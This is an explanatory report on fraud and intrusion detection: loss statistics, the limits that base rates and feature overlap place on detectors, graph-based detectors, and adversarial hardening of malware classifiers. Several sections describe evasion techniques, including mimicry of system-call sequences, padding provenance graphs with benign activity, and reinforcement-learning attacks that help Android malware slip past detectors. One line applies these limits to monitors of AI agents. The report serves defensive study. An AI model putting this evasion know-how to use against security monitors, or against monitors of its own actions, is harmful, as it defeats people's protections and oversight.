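A thief who logs in with a stolen password may stand out by location or device, which Microsoft's check for unfamiliar sign-ins looks for, but a thief who controls the owner's computer can avoid that check. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, counted 37,646 cases in 2025 in which a criminal got into a customer's account online, by phone or through an app and moved money out (*Annual Fraud Report 2026*). A second proof of identity is less effective because criminals also trick people into revealing one-time passcodes, especially in card fraud.

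An intruder inside a company's network may not need malware to control other computers. Windows includes tools for running commands on them, and IT departments add more for controlling screens remotely and distributing software. An intruder can install ransomware with the same tools an administrator uses to install updates. A detector can easily recognise the tool, but its use is weak evidence of an intrusion when administrators use it every day. The log doesn't show whether anyone requested the work. Fraudsters do something similar to people at home, offering to "fix" a computer and asking for remote access.

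An invoice from a colleague's hijacked email account comes from the right address and may continue a real conversation. The only false detail may be the bank account number. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes a buyer in Missouri who was about to complete a property purchase in March 2025. The buyer received instructions for paying over $1.3 million in a compromised email that appeared to come from the title company, which handles the paperwork and money in an American property sale. The buyer had good reason to expect such a message. The owner of the receiving account was also a victim, of a different scam, and had been told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong.

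In the fourth case, the account's owner makes the payment willingly after a fraudster lies about who will receive the money or what it is for. British banks call this authorised push payment fraud. The customer uses their own phone and password, and would probably confirm the payment if the bank asked. UK Finance notes that investment scams often start with small payments that don't look unusual. Victims of romance scams made 9.7 payments on average, so the fraudster was already a familiar payee by the time of the later payments.

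### How much money is involved

The table shows losses from these and related frauds. The European figures cover all payment fraud in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Business email compromise reported to the FBI | $2.95bn | $2.77bn | $3.05bn |
| Authorised push payment fraud in the UK | £459.7m | £484.0m | £576.4m |
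| All payment fraud in the European Economic Area | €3.5bn | €4.2bn | – |

Business email compromise includes both imitating a trusted sender and hijacking an account. The FBI received 24,768 complaints about it in 2025, with an average loss of about $123,000. The FBI figures come from victims' own reports, so they leave out anyone who didn't complain. The British figures cover 248,070 cases that banks confirmed in 2025, and count losses before refunds. Victims got back £354.3 million.

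The European figures come from the European Banking Authority (2025), which published them with the European Central Bank. Credit transfers, in which the payer tells a bank to send money, accounted for €2.2 billion of the 2024 fraud total. Customers bore about 85 per cent of those losses, mainly because scammers tricked them into making the payments. According to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025), more than half of credit-transfer fraud by value involved manipulating the payer.

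British losses have shifted towards fraud that banks find harder to detect. In some scams, the victim means to pay a real solicitor or supplier but sends the money to a criminal's account. A bank may catch this by comparing the name the customer typed with the name on the account. These scams fell from over half of authorised push payment losses in 2020 to just under a quarter in 2025. In others, such as investment and romance scams, the money reaches the person the victim meant to pay, so the names match. Losses from this second group rose 35 per cent in 2025, to £437 million. Some of that increase comes from older crimes, because victims can take years to realise they were defrauded.

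### A limit on every detector

Suppose a bank knew exactly how often each combination of features occurred among harmful payments (the distribution P₁) and among harmless ones (P₀). A detector flags some set A of feature combinations. Its true-positive rate is P₁(A), the share of harmful payments that fall in A, and its false-positive rate is P₀(A).

The total variation distance, TV, measures how far apart the two distributions are. It is the largest difference that any set can produce:

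TV(P₁, P₀) = maximum over all sets A of |P₁(A) − P₀(A)|

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Since the detector's own set is one of those in the comparison, it follows that

true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ TV(P₁, P₀)

If the total variation distance between the features of harmful and ordinary cases is 0.05 and the false-positive rate is 0.1 per cent, no detector using those features can catch more than 5.1 per cent of harmful cases. A better model or more training data can't raise this limit, because it comes from the features. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) applies the limit to software that monitors AI agents, and *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) discusses it for detectors of AI-written text.

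A hypothetical bank with only two features, the size of a payment and whether the customer has paid that person before, might have these distributions:

| Payment | Share of harmless payments | Share of harmful payments | Difference in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Known payee, small | 60% | 57% | −3 |
| Known payee, large | 25% | 23% | −2 |
| New payee, small | 10% | 12% | +2 |
| New payee, large | 5% | 8% | +3 |

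Flagging every payment to a new payee gives the largest possible difference. It catches 20 per cent of the harmful payments and flags 15 per cent of the harmless ones, so the distance is 0.05.

But at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, this bank can't come close to catching 5.1 per cent of the harmful payments. The best it can do is flag one in 50 of the large payments to new payees at random, which catches 0.16 per cent of the harmful payments. The limit is an upper bound, and the best detection rate a detector can achieve may be far lower.

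*On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) shows that some distributions allow a detector to reach the limit. Suppose 5 per cent of harmful payments went to accounts on a list of known criminals, no harmless payment did, and all other payments looked alike. The distance would again be 0.05. A detector that flagged every payment to a listed account, plus a random 0.1 per cent of the rest, would catch 5.095 per cent of the harmful payments.

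A real bank has to estimate both distributions, often from few confirmed frauds, which makes detection harder. It can do better by judging several events from the same criminal together. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* reviews research on AI-written text which found that the number of independent samples needed for reliable detection grows in proportion to one over the square of the distance between the distributions. For a distance of 0.05, that is on the order of 400 samples. British cases of authorised push payment fraud in 2025 involved about two payments each.

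### Why extra information can help

Discarding information can never raise the limit, because a detector given the full record could shorten it and then apply any rule that works on the shortened one. The full record therefore allows every choice of alerts that the shortened one allows, and possibly others.

The same reasoning applies to anything calculated from the existing features, including a neural network's internal values. Such calculations may make a difference easier to find, but they can't create one. Removing a spurious feature can still improve a real detector, because training on that feature may have left the detector well below the limit.

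New information, such as who normally deals with whom, can raise the limit. Suppose accountants and engineers each make half of a company's logins. Accountants normally use the payroll server and engineers the software server, but each group uses the other's server in 2 per cent of its logins. An intruder who has stolen passwords from both groups uses each group's passwords equally often, and always logs in to the server that the password's owner rarely uses.

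A detector that uses only the user's department can't tell harmful logins from harmless ones, because half of each kind come from each department. Using only the server doesn't help either, because each server receives half of each kind. In both cases the distance is 0. With the department and server together, the distance is 0.98. A detector that flags every login where the department and server don't match catches all the intruder's logins and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest, which is why detectors built on relationships are appealing.

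Checking for unusual access or contacts wouldn't catch an intruder who used an accountant's password to read the payroll, and it might not expose a hijacked email account that writes to the owner's usual contacts. In such cases, the useful evidence may come from other sources.

The City of Portland nearly lost more than $6 million to a payment that looked like routine city business. The US Attorney's Office for the District of Oregon (2025), in *United States Files Forfeiture Action to Recover $6.7 Million in Stolen Funds*, alleges that a scammer posed as an employee of one of the city's contractors, got into a payment system and changed the contractor's bank details. The city then made a payment meant for the real contractor. When the case reached the FBI team that helps banks freeze stolen money, the team found that the receiving account was the one from the Missouri property fraud. The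 receiving bank had already frozen the account and asked the bank in Oregon to check the payment instructions, which turned out to be fraudulent. The complaint from Missouri had led to the discovery of the Portland fraud.

Sometimes a person notices signs of fraud that a payment system can't detect. UK Finance describes two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 for gutter work and came into a bank branch because the roofers wanted another £15,000. The roofers had followed them and were waiting outside in a van. A member of staff called the police, who arrested the two people in the van on suspicion of fraud.

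### When nearly every alert is false

Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all events that are harmful. Suppose a large online service has 10 million logins a day, of which 10 are malicious, and its detector has a true-positive rate of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
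| Malicious | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Benign | about 10,000 | about 9,990,000 | 9,999,990 |

Only about one alert in 1,100 is correct. A perfect true-positive rate would add just one more correct alert, so the false-positive rate matters far more. If T is the true-positive rate, F the false-positive rate and b the base rate, then

precision = bT / (bT + (1 − b)F)

For half the alerts to be correct, a detector that raises 9 correct alerts a day can raise only 9 false ones from 9,999,990 benign logins. That is a false-positive rate of about 9 in 10 million, roughly 1,100 times lower than before.

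A large total variation distance doesn't solve this problem. The rule that flagged mismatches between departments and servers had a distance of 0.98, but its 2 per cent false-positive rate would produce about 200,000 false alerts a day here. For half the alerts to be correct, the detector must flag malicious logins at about a million times the rate it flags benign ones.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) made this argument for a much smaller network. The fallacy is to judge an alert by the detector's accuracy and forget how rare intrusions are. Axelsson assumed a few dozen computers that produced a million log records a day, and two intrusions a day that each affected ten records, which gives a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, a third of its alerts would be false at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000.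 At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2 per cent of the alerts would be correct.

Axelsson then compared published test results with the target false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. The anomaly detectors' rates were at least ten times higher. Some signature-based detectors came close to the target, but the tests used simulated traffic, and the detectors did much worse on unfamiliar attacks.

Axelsson found no experiments in computer security on how many false alerts people will tolerate, but studies of power stations and other industrial plants suggested that most operators would stop trusting an alarm that was wrong half the time. Burglars can exploit this distrust, and Axelsson cites advice from 1948 that they should try to get past an alarm during normal working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

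Axelsson guessed his base rate, but the rate of payment fraud has been measured. The European Banking Authority puts fraud at about 0.002 per cent of the total value of payments in 2024, which happens to equal Axelsson's 2 in 100,000. At that rate, €1 million in payments contains about €20 of fraud. A detector with the same error rates by value as the login detector would stop about €18 of that fraud and €1,000 of legitimate payments. Card fraud is more common, at 0.033 per cent of the value of card payments according to the European Central Bank. At that rate, the same detector would stop about €297 of fraud for every €1,000 of legitimate payments.

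These ratios matter most when a person has to investigate each alert. If the system instead asks the user for a passcode, 10,000 unnecessary requests among 10 million logins may be a minor nuisance. But a correct passcode shows only that someone has the user's phone or has persuaded the user to share the code, and asking for one doesn't stop a customer who wants to make the payment.

### Unusual but harmless

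Anomaly detectors also make the opposite mistake and flag legitimate events that rarely happen. Buying a house may involve the largest payment a person ever makes, to a lawyer they have never paid before. The Missouri fraud looked like this too. A bank that delays every such payment will stop some thefts but also make some buyers miss their purchase date.

Emergency logins have the same problem. If a company's main server fails at night, an engineer on holiday may log in from a hotel, using an emergency account that nobody has touched for a year. The time, place and account are all unusual, but blocking the login would prolong the failure. Making an exception for emergencies is risky, though, because criminals often claim to be in a hurry. In what British banks call a CEO scam, for example, someone impersonates a senior manager and demands an urgent payment.

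What counts as unusual also depends on the account. A £50,000 transfer would stand out in most personal accounts but not in many business accounts. UK Finance gives this as one reason fraudulent invoices to businesses are hard to spot. In 2025, 68 per cent of losses from invoice scams, or £28 million, came from business accounts.

A detector can update its record of past behaviour so that it treats a new activity as normal. This reduces repeated false alarms, but Axelsson warns that an attacker can also use these updates to train the detector to accept harmful activity. A romance scammer who begins with small requests may do the same unintentionally.

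A rule with very low precision can still be useful if checking its alerts costs little. Suppose a company makes 10,000 payments a year to suppliers, of which 200 go to bank accounts it has never paid before, and one of those is fraudulent. Flagging every new account catches the fraud but is wrong 199 times out of 200. An employee can phone each supplier, using a number from the company's own records or, for a new supplier, from an independent source. Two hundred phone calls cost far less than the $123,000 that the FBI's complainants lost on average. The same call wouldn't protect the victim of an investment scam, because the fraudster who answered would be the person the victim meant to pay.

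## How well do detectors that model relationships between parties work?

In the example of the accountants and engineers, the intruder could be detected only by considering the user's department and the server together. Detectors that model relationships look for this kind of evidence in real records. Many treat activity as a graph, in which each party is a node and each login, message or payment is a link between two nodes.

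### Turning activity into a graph

*Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models* (Altman, Blanuša and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. Account A sends $1,400 to account C. Four weeks later C sends 1,200 Swiss francs to account D, and five weeks after that D sends $1,100 back to A. Any of these payments could be ordinary, but together they form a cycle, which is a strong sign of money laundering. A detector that scores each payment alone can't detect the cycle.

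The simplest way to use a graph is to calculate features from it, such as how many accounts one account has paid, and give them to an ordinary model. A detector can also search for particular shapes, such as cycles. A graph neural network instead learns which patterns matter. It starts with a list of numbers for each node and updates every list using the node's neighbours. One common design, GraphSAGE, does it this way:

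new list = σ(W × [the node's own list, the average of its neighbours' lists])

W is a table of weights that the network learns in training, and σ is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative results with zero. After one update, a node's list reflects its direct neighbours, and after two updates it also reflects their neighbours. The network then calculates a score from the final list.

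### Chains of logins

Hopper, the detector tested on Dropbox's logins, treats computers as nodes and logins as links. Suppose an intruder takes over Alice's laptop and uses her password to log in to server Y. The intruder finds Bob's password there and uses it to log in to server Z. On its own, the last login looks like Bob moving from Y to Z. Hopper traces it back to Alice's laptop by looking for logins to Y in the previous 24 hours, the longest a session could last at Dropbox.

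Hopper raises an alert about a chain of logins only if someone switched to another person's credentials along the way and the chain reached a machine that the person who started it hadn't used in the past 30 days. Ho and colleagues chose these conditions because intruders usually move through a network to reach something their first victim couldn't access.

If Bob had also logged in to Y that day, the login to Z could be Bob's own. In such unclear cases, Hopper measures how rare the chain is in three ways: its rarest login before the possible switch, its rarest login from the switch onwards, and how often anyone has moved between its first and last machines. It multiplies the results, so a chain that is rarer than 90, 80 and 95 per cent of past chains on the three measures scores 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or 0.684. Hopper raises an alert if the score is as high as the top scores from the past month.

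Dropbox knew of no real attack of this kind on its network. Ho and colleagues therefore added 326 simulated attacks to 13 months of logins, which already contained one attack by the company's own security testers. Hopper caught 309 of the 327 attacks and raised about nine false alarms a day.

An earlier detector, SAL, looks for unusual links one login at a time. It raised 27,927 false alarms to catch as many attacks as Hopper caught with 3,560. When Ho and colleagues limited SAL to about as many false alarms as Hopper, it caught only 156 attacks. Both detectors had data on which machines normally connect, so Hopper's advantage came from following chains of logins and checking for a change of credentials.

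Because real attacks are rare, nearly all of Hopper's alerts would still be false. But a security team can check nine alerts a day, and some of the false alarms looked avoidable. When the switch of credentials was clear, about 40 per cent of false alarms came from administrators setting up laptops for new owners at a remote office.

Hopper missed 18 attacks. It missed nine because the records listed the wrong owner or type for a machine, and the other nine followed routes that legitimate users had taken on at least three earlier days. The results come from a single company that gives employees access to little beyond what they need. At a company where many employees can access everything, an intruder may never have to switch credentials.

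### Email from a colleague's account, or under a colleague's name

Some of the same researchers had earlier studied phishing sent from hijacked work accounts. *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (Ho, Cidon and colleagues, 2019) used 113 million emails sent by employees of 92 organisations, all customers of the security company Barracuda Networks. Its detector uses the history of who writes to whom, though it doesn't build a full graph.

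The detector compares the recipients of each email with every group of people that anyone in the organisation wrote to in the previous month. It uses Jaccard similarity, the number of people in both groups divided by the number in either. If a new email goes to Ana, Ben, Cara and Dev, and the most similar earlier group was Ana, Ben and Eli, the similarity is 2/5, or 0.4. The detector also considers the number of recipients, how obscure the linked websites are, and whether the text contains phrases common in phishing.

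Ho and colleagues trained the detector on emails from April to June 2018 and tested it on emails from the next four months, retraining it each month. It caught 96 of 110 known attacks, including 49 that nobody had reported. It also raised 316 false alarms among 87 million emails, so about 23 per cent of its alerts were correct. At the 40 organisations that had supplied no emails for the original training, it caught 91 per cent of known attacks, a much better result than most intrusion detectors achieved on unfamiliar networks.

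However, the relationship between sender and recipients contributed only a small part of this. The similarity measure had an importance weight of 0.17 in the model, compared with 0.34 for the number of recipients and 0.42 for the obscurity of the links. The detector was mostly recognising mass mailings with unfamiliar links. In the attacks that Ho and colleagues studied when designing it, 95 per cent of the hijacked accounts had written to at least 25 people.

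An intruder who sends one customer a false invoice with no link would probably get past the detector. Such an attack is also less likely to be among the 110 known attacks, which were identified through users' reports and the researchers' own detectors, so the true detection rate for email from hijacked accounts is probably below 87 per cent.

Barracuda's BEC-Guard is designed to detect emails that outsiders send under an employee's name. *High Precision Detection of Business Email Compromise* (Cidon, Gavish and colleagues, 2019) explains that BEC-Guard counts how often each name has appeared with each email address. If a message comes from "Jane Smith" at an address that Jane Smith doesn't normally use, BEC-Guard treats it as a possible impersonation and then examines the text and links.

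| | Alerts that were correct | Legitimate emails flagged | Labelled attacks caught |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Names and addresses only | 11.7% | 1 in 6,300 | 100% |
| Names and addresses, then text and links | 98.2% | 1 in 5.3 million | 96.9% |

Most first-stage false alarms came from employees using a personal or old university address. Few of those emails also asked for an urgent payment or linked to an obscure website, so the second stage removed nearly all of these false alarms.

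The share of attacks caught is less reliable. Cidon and colleagues found attacks for the test by searching for emails that combined an employee's name with an unfamiliar sending or reply address. BEC-Guard looks for the same combination, so other kinds of attack couldn't count as missed. They also split the emails into training and test sets at random instead of by date, which risks leakage between the sets.

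At five customer organisations that had reported missed attacks, BEC-Guard caught 60 attacks in a month and missed at least five others. Two of the missed attacks impersonated someone outside the organisation, and one used a job title instead of a name. BEC-Guard wasn't designed to detect these three, or attacks from hijacked accounts, where the sender's name and address match.

### Bitcoin payments after a market closed

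*Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin* (Weber, Weidele and colleagues, 2019) introduced a widely used dataset of Bitcoin transactions, known as the Elliptic data after the company that labelled it. Each node is a transaction, and each link shows bitcoin passing from one transaction to the next. Of the 203,769 transactions, 4,545 are labelled illicit because they came from scams, ransomware and similar sources, 42,019 are labelled legitimate, and the rest are unlabelled.

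The data consist of 49 snapshots, about two weeks apart. Weber and colleagues trained on the first 34 and tested on the rest.

| Method | F1 for illicit transactions |
|---|---:|
| Random forest, each transaction's own features | 0.694 |
| Random forest, with summaries of neighbouring transactions | 0.788 |
| The same, with a graph network's output added | 0.796 |
| Basic graph network | 0.628 |
| Improved graph network | 0.705 |
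| Graph network that adapts over time | 0.720 |

Information about neighbours clearly helped the random forest, but simple summaries, such as the largest and smallest values among the neighbours, provided nearly all the benefit. No graph network did as well on its own.

Every method did badly after a dark market, an online marketplace for illegal goods, closed at the 43rd snapshot. This was a sudden case of concept drift. Weber and colleagues retrained the random forest after each snapshot, generously assuming that correct labels were immediately available, but it still couldn't reliably find new illicit transactions.

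Maganti (2026) reports in *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* that, during the test period, illicit transactions fell from 11.1 per cent of labelled transactions in the last snapshot before the closure to 1.8 per cent in the next. Three snapshots later, only three of 960 were illicit. Maganti attributes the collapse mainly to this change in the base rate, but also describes a fall in recall, which a lower base rate doesn't cause by itself. The remaining illicit transactions had probably changed too, which would also explain why retraining didn't help.

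In Maganti's tests, a random forest reached an F1 of 0.821 over the whole test period, compared with 0.689 for the best graph network. The networks should have had an advantage, because Maganti used their scores on the test data to decide when to stop training.

Maganti also reports that randomly shuffling a graph network's links raised its F1 from 0.290 to 0.380. One explanation is that most illicit transactions have legitimate neighbours, so averaging over neighbours makes them look legitimate. But the same kind of network scored 0.689 with the real links in the main test. The shuffling result therefore shows that real links can lower performance in a poorly performing set-up, and is only weak evidence against using them in general.

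All these scores may be too high. *Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics* (Liang, Trimborn and van Giersbergen, 2026) describes an audit which found that many of the Elliptic features summarise an address's activity up to a date after the test period. A detector in use would not have that information. Transactions that share an address also share some feature values, so a model can score well by recognising addresses it has already seen.

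Liang and colleagues examined Elliptic++, a later version of the Elliptic dataset that labels about 265,000 Bitcoin addresses instead of transactions. Its creators had split the addresses into training and test sets by their position in the file, which mixed earlier and later addresses. Liang and colleagues split them by date and recalculated the features so that the training data contained nothing from the test period.

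| Test | Random forest: precision | Random forest: recall | Random forest: F1 | Logistic regression: F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original division | 0.916 | 0.787 | 0.846 | 0.110 |
| Divided by date | 0.381 | 0.196 | 0.257 | 0.288 |
| Divided by date, features recalculated | 0.407 | 0.228 | 0.291 | 0.285 |

Almost all of this drop came from testing on later addresses. A change in the base rate can't explain it, because illicit addresses made up 5.4 per cent of the training data and 5.3 per cent of the test data. The recalculated features made little difference, since they changed for only 1.45 per cent of training addresses. The market closure falls within the test period, so the figures don't show how much the random forest would have declined without it.

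### Laundering across several banks

A Bitcoin investigator can see every payment, but a bank sees only those that involve its own customers. In the cycle example, A and C have accounts at one bank and D at another. D's bank sees the payments from C to D and from D to A, but not the first payment, from A to C.

Banks rarely release payment records, and their labels are incomplete because much laundering goes undetected. Altman and colleagues therefore built a simulator in which people and companies earn, spend and move money across many banks, and a few launder the proceeds of crimes such as smuggling. The criminals use eight patterns, including cycles, payments that spread from one account to many, and payments that spread out and later come together again. They also launder some money by paying employees and suppliers. Depending on the dataset, one transaction in 807 or one in 1,750 is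 laundering.

The simulator tracks where all the money comes from, so every label is correct. Researchers can hide other banks' records to measure what one bank would miss. But a detector trained on the simulated data may learn how the simulated criminals behave, and real criminals may behave differently.

Graph networks have done better in simulation than on the Elliptic data. In *AMLgentex* (2025), another simulation, two kinds of graph network outperformed logistic regression and an ordinary neural network. This test pooled the records of all the banks, which real banks can't normally do. When the training and test periods overlapped less, performance fell and then partly recovered, so the age of the training data didn't fully predict how much performance dropped.

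*Pricing Cross-Bank Context in Federated Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) sets out three levels of information that banks could use about the account at the other end of a payment. At the lowest level, each bank uses only what it already records, such as the payment's amount, time and direction. At the second, it also learns how many payments the other account has sent and received. At the highest, the other bank shares a calculated summary of that account's surroundings in the payment graph. Each higher level gives the detector more evidence but reveals more about customers.

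Tian, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Collaborative Anti-Money Laundering Among Financial Institutions*, used real transactions from the Chinese payment platform Alipay and from E-Commerce Bank. They report that their method could find laundering groups with accounts at both institutions. This finding supports sharing information, but it doesn't show that a model trained at one institution would work at the other.

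*Networked Markets, Fragmented Data* (2025) comes closer to testing that, with countries instead of banks. The researchers left one country at a time out of the training data and then tested the model there. Overall performance changed little, although it fell in a major financial centre when they left that centre out. The area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.61 in Germany and 0.62 in Italy, even after an improvement.

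A claim that a method adapts to new data can also mean only that it works after being retrained on that data. *AMLNet* (2025) reports an F1 of 0.69 on a second laundering dataset, but the researchers had retrained the detector on that dataset. A bank that buys a ready-trained model needs to know how it performs before retraining, which neither this test nor the one with Alipay's data measures.

### Imitating ordinary activity

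An attacker can also try to make a harmful sequence of actions resemble a normal one. Wagner and Soto's *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2002) examines this approach against detectors that watch a single computer. Some of these detectors record the order of a program's system calls (its requests to the operating system) and raise an alarm when the order is unfamiliar.

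A simplified detector could store every pair of consecutive system calls observed in normal use. Suppose a program normally makes the calls open, read, close, open, write, close. An attack that makes a read followed directly by a write creates a new pair and triggers an alarm. If the attacker adds a close and an open between them, the order becomes read, close, open, write, and every pair is already stored. The added calls can act on a file that doesn't matter to the attack, because the detector records only the names of the calls.

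Newer detectors combine such events into a provenance graph. Its nodes are programs, files and network connections, and its links show, for example, which program wrote a file or started another program. A graph gives more context than a sequence, but an attacker can add to a graph too. *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do* (Goyal et al., 2023) demonstrates such an attack. According to *ProvAgent* (2026), the attack adds ordinary activity around the malicious program so that the program's neighbourhood in the graph resembles a harmless one.

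A detector that averages over neighbours has the same weakness as a spam filter that adds up words, because an attacker can offset suspicious signals by adding harmless ones. Suppose two of a malicious program's four links are suspicious. If the program also opens 36 ordinary files, the suspicious share falls from 50 to 5 per cent, although the program does just as much harm.

Imitation has worked well against existing detectors. *SoK* (2026), a review of intrusion detection on individual computers, cites a study in which it evaded every graph-based detector tested without changing the attack's effect. Small changes to commands were also enough to avoid many hand-written rules. *Marlin* (2024) describes a later attack, ProvNinja, that replaces conspicuous steps with chains of less noticeable ones.

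Two detectors from 2026 resisted the attack by Goyal and colleagues better. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) tested one of them by adding 1,000 to 5,000 disguising links to the graph. The detector became slightly less accurate overall, but the links didn't hide the malicious activity. It scores a program's attributes, its position in the graph and its chain of causes separately, and raises an alert only if at least four of seven votes agree. An attacker who makes one of these look normal may still leave the others looking suspicious.

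*ProvAgent* learns what is normal for each kind of program instead of for the computer as a whole. If a web server starts opening files as a text editor would, that activity looks ordinary for the computer but unusual for a web server, so the disguise can make the program look more suspicious. Performance stayed stable in the researchers' test, but both groups of researchers reused an attack designed for older detectors. An attacker who knew about the new detectors could add activity that is normal for that kind of program, or try to change enough of the votes.

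### What an attacker can't easily copy

An attacker who controls one party can change that party's behaviour, but usually can't change what others did before the attack. In the simulations at Dropbox, some intruders used only routes that legitimate users had already taken, and only accounts whose owners had recently logged in to the same machine. Hopper still caught 38 of these 41 attacks.

Ho and colleagues chose 50 employees at random as first victims. From 37 of their computers, an intruder either could not reach a high-value server at all or had to make at least one rarely seen login to do so. Other employees' habits and permissions determined this, and an intruder on one laptop couldn't change them.

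A long history also takes a lot of work to fake. An outsider might have to send hundreds of harmless emails under an employee's name before BEC-Guard would classify a false address as familiar and the outsider could ask for money. Cidon and colleagues had never seen an attacker impersonate an employee from the same address more than 20 times. The effort may still be worthwhile when one victim can lose a lot of money, as in romance scams.

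Hijacking an account is quicker, because the account already has a history. More than 80 per cent of the phishing attacks that Ho and colleagues studied happened during the account owner's normal working hours, and one attacker replied to recipients who asked whether the email was genuine. But an intruder in a supplier's mailbox can't change the buyer's payment records, which will show that earlier payments went to a different bank account.

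Earlier activity helps a detector only if the detector links it to current activity. Hopper does this only within a 24-hour limit. Malware on a shared server could wait until that limit had passed and act when Bob next logged in, so that the chain of logins would appear to start with Bob. Doubling the limit would force the intruder to wait longer, but it also reduced Hopper's detection rate from 94.5 to 89.9 per cent, because more logins then had several possible causes. An intruder who can delete or backdate the login records may not need to wait.

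Evidence from another party is also much less useful if the attacker controls that party too. In the laundering patterns that Altman and colleagues simulate, one criminal owns or controls every account, sometimes through shell companies. The criminal can trade among the accounts for months to give each a convincing history. A bank then has to find out who really owns the accounts, which it may not be able to do from the payment graph alone.

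## What makes a detector harder to fool, and what does it cost?

Most defences against adversarial inputs change either the examples a detector trains on or the kinds of score it can give. A detector that resists every known attack can still miss new malware that wasn't designed to fool it. Distribution shift has separate remedies, such as retraining on recent malware or, as Kaya and colleagues tried, training on data from real computers.

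### Training on attacks

In adversarial training, developers attack their own detector, add the inputs that got through to the training data with the correct label, and train it again. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, write the aim as a min-max problem:

choose θ to minimise the average, over training examples (x, y), of max L(g(x′), y) for x′ ∈ Δ(x)

Here θ is the model's parameters, x is a feature list and y is its correct label. Δ(x) is the set of altered versions of x an attacker could make, and the loss L grows as the score g moves away from the correct label. The inner step finds the altered version with the highest loss, and the outer step adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on such versions.

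The result depends on what Δ(x) contains, so the training attacks should produce working programs. A network detector gains nothing from learning to flag connections whose totals and averages contradict each other, because no real connection looks like that, and such training may make it worse at judging real traffic. If Δ(x) leaves out changes that real attackers make, the detector remains vulnerable to them.

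REPLICANT is an attack program that uses reinforcement learning to help Android malware evade detection. At each step it either copies a fragment of code from a harmless app into the malware or submits the malware to the detector. It receives a reward for evading the detector and a small penalty for every step, so it learns which additions tend to work and when a query is worth making.

McFadden and colleagues used it to harden seven detectors over 15 rounds. In each round, a fresh copy of REPLICANT learned to evade the current detector with full access to its scores. The researchers added every evasive sample produced during that learning to the training data and retrained the detector. They then did the same with the code-copying attack of Pierazzi and colleagues, which always adds the fragment that lowers the score most. The table shows averages across the seven detectors.

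| Detector trained on | Evasion by REPLICANT | Evasion by Pierazzi and colleagues' attack | F1 in the first month |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary data only | – | – | 0.804 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues' attack | 62.4% | 35.6% | 0.773 |
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% | 0.748 |

Detectors improved more from training on REPLICANT's samples because those samples were more varied. The other attack mostly reused the same few fragments, so detectors trained on its samples learned little about the rest.

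Making the detectors harder to fool lowered F1 from 0.787 to 0.608 for SecSVM but hardly changed it for DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses DREBIN's features. These figures don't show how much of the drop came from missed malware and how much from false alarms.

The protection also depended on which fragments of harmless code the detectors were trained on. When the defender and the attacker had the same half of the collection, REPLICANT evaded the hardened detectors 8.7 per cent of the time. When the attacker also had the other half, the rate rose to 91.3 per cent. The detectors had learned to resist only the particular fragments used in training.

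McFadden and colleagues also didn't build and run the altered apps. They calculated each fragment's effect on the features in advance and assumed the fragments were safe to copy. Scano and colleagues found that copied code often broke the apps, so some of the training attacks may not correspond to working malware.

### Scores that can't fall when content is added

A monotonic detector never lowers its score when a feature appears or increases. In the linear example with three suspicious features, the malware scored 2.6, and four harmless additions with negative weights brought it down to −0.3. A monotonic version allows no negative weights, so those four additions, or any number of others, would leave the score at 2.6 or raise it.

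An attacker can still evade the detector by removing or hiding features. If they hide the features weighted +1.5 and +1.2, the score falls to −0.1 and the malware passes.

The restriction also stops harmless evidence from counting in favour of harmless programs. Suppose a remote-support tool has the suspicious features weighted +1.2 and +0.9 and all four harmless features. The original detector gives it a score of −1.8. With the negative weights set to zero and the others unchanged, the tool scores 1.1, which causes a false alarm. Raising the threshold to 1.1 would clear the tool, but it would also clear any malware with only those two suspicious features.

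According to *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026), Incer and colleagues proposed a monotonic malware detector in 2018 and accepted a drop of about 13 per cent in its detection rate in exchange for security. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) reports that it detected 62 per cent of malware in a time-ordered test on more than 1.1 million programs. Monotonic detectors did much better on a small set of PDFs, averaging 99 per cent accuracy, but they still wrongly flagged up to 2 per cent of harmless files, compared with 0.07 per cent for an ordinary neural network.

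Herzog and colleagues tried to reduce the drawbacks of making a detector harder to fool with a detector called MalSets. Most detectors that use DREBIN's features keep a fixed list chosen during training, which in this study covered only about 28 per cent of the feature strings in a typical app. MalSets uses a general text model to turn every string into numbers, including strings that first appear years later. A small network converts these into 200 values per string, and the detector keeps the largest value in each position across the whole app, so adding a string can raise these values but never lower them. For example, if the largest values in two positions are 0.8 and 0.3, adding a string with values 0.2 and 0.9 changes them to 0.8 and 0.9. A final layer without negative weights then adds up the 200 values.

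They trained on Android apps from 2021 and tested on apps from July 2022 to December 2024, with 400 new labels a month for retraining.

| Type of detector | F1, ordinary version | F1, monotonic version |
|---|---:|---:|
| DREBIN | 0.305 | 0.236 |
| LightGBM | 0.381 | 0.239 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.375 | 0.131 |
| MalSets | 0.481 | 0.384 |

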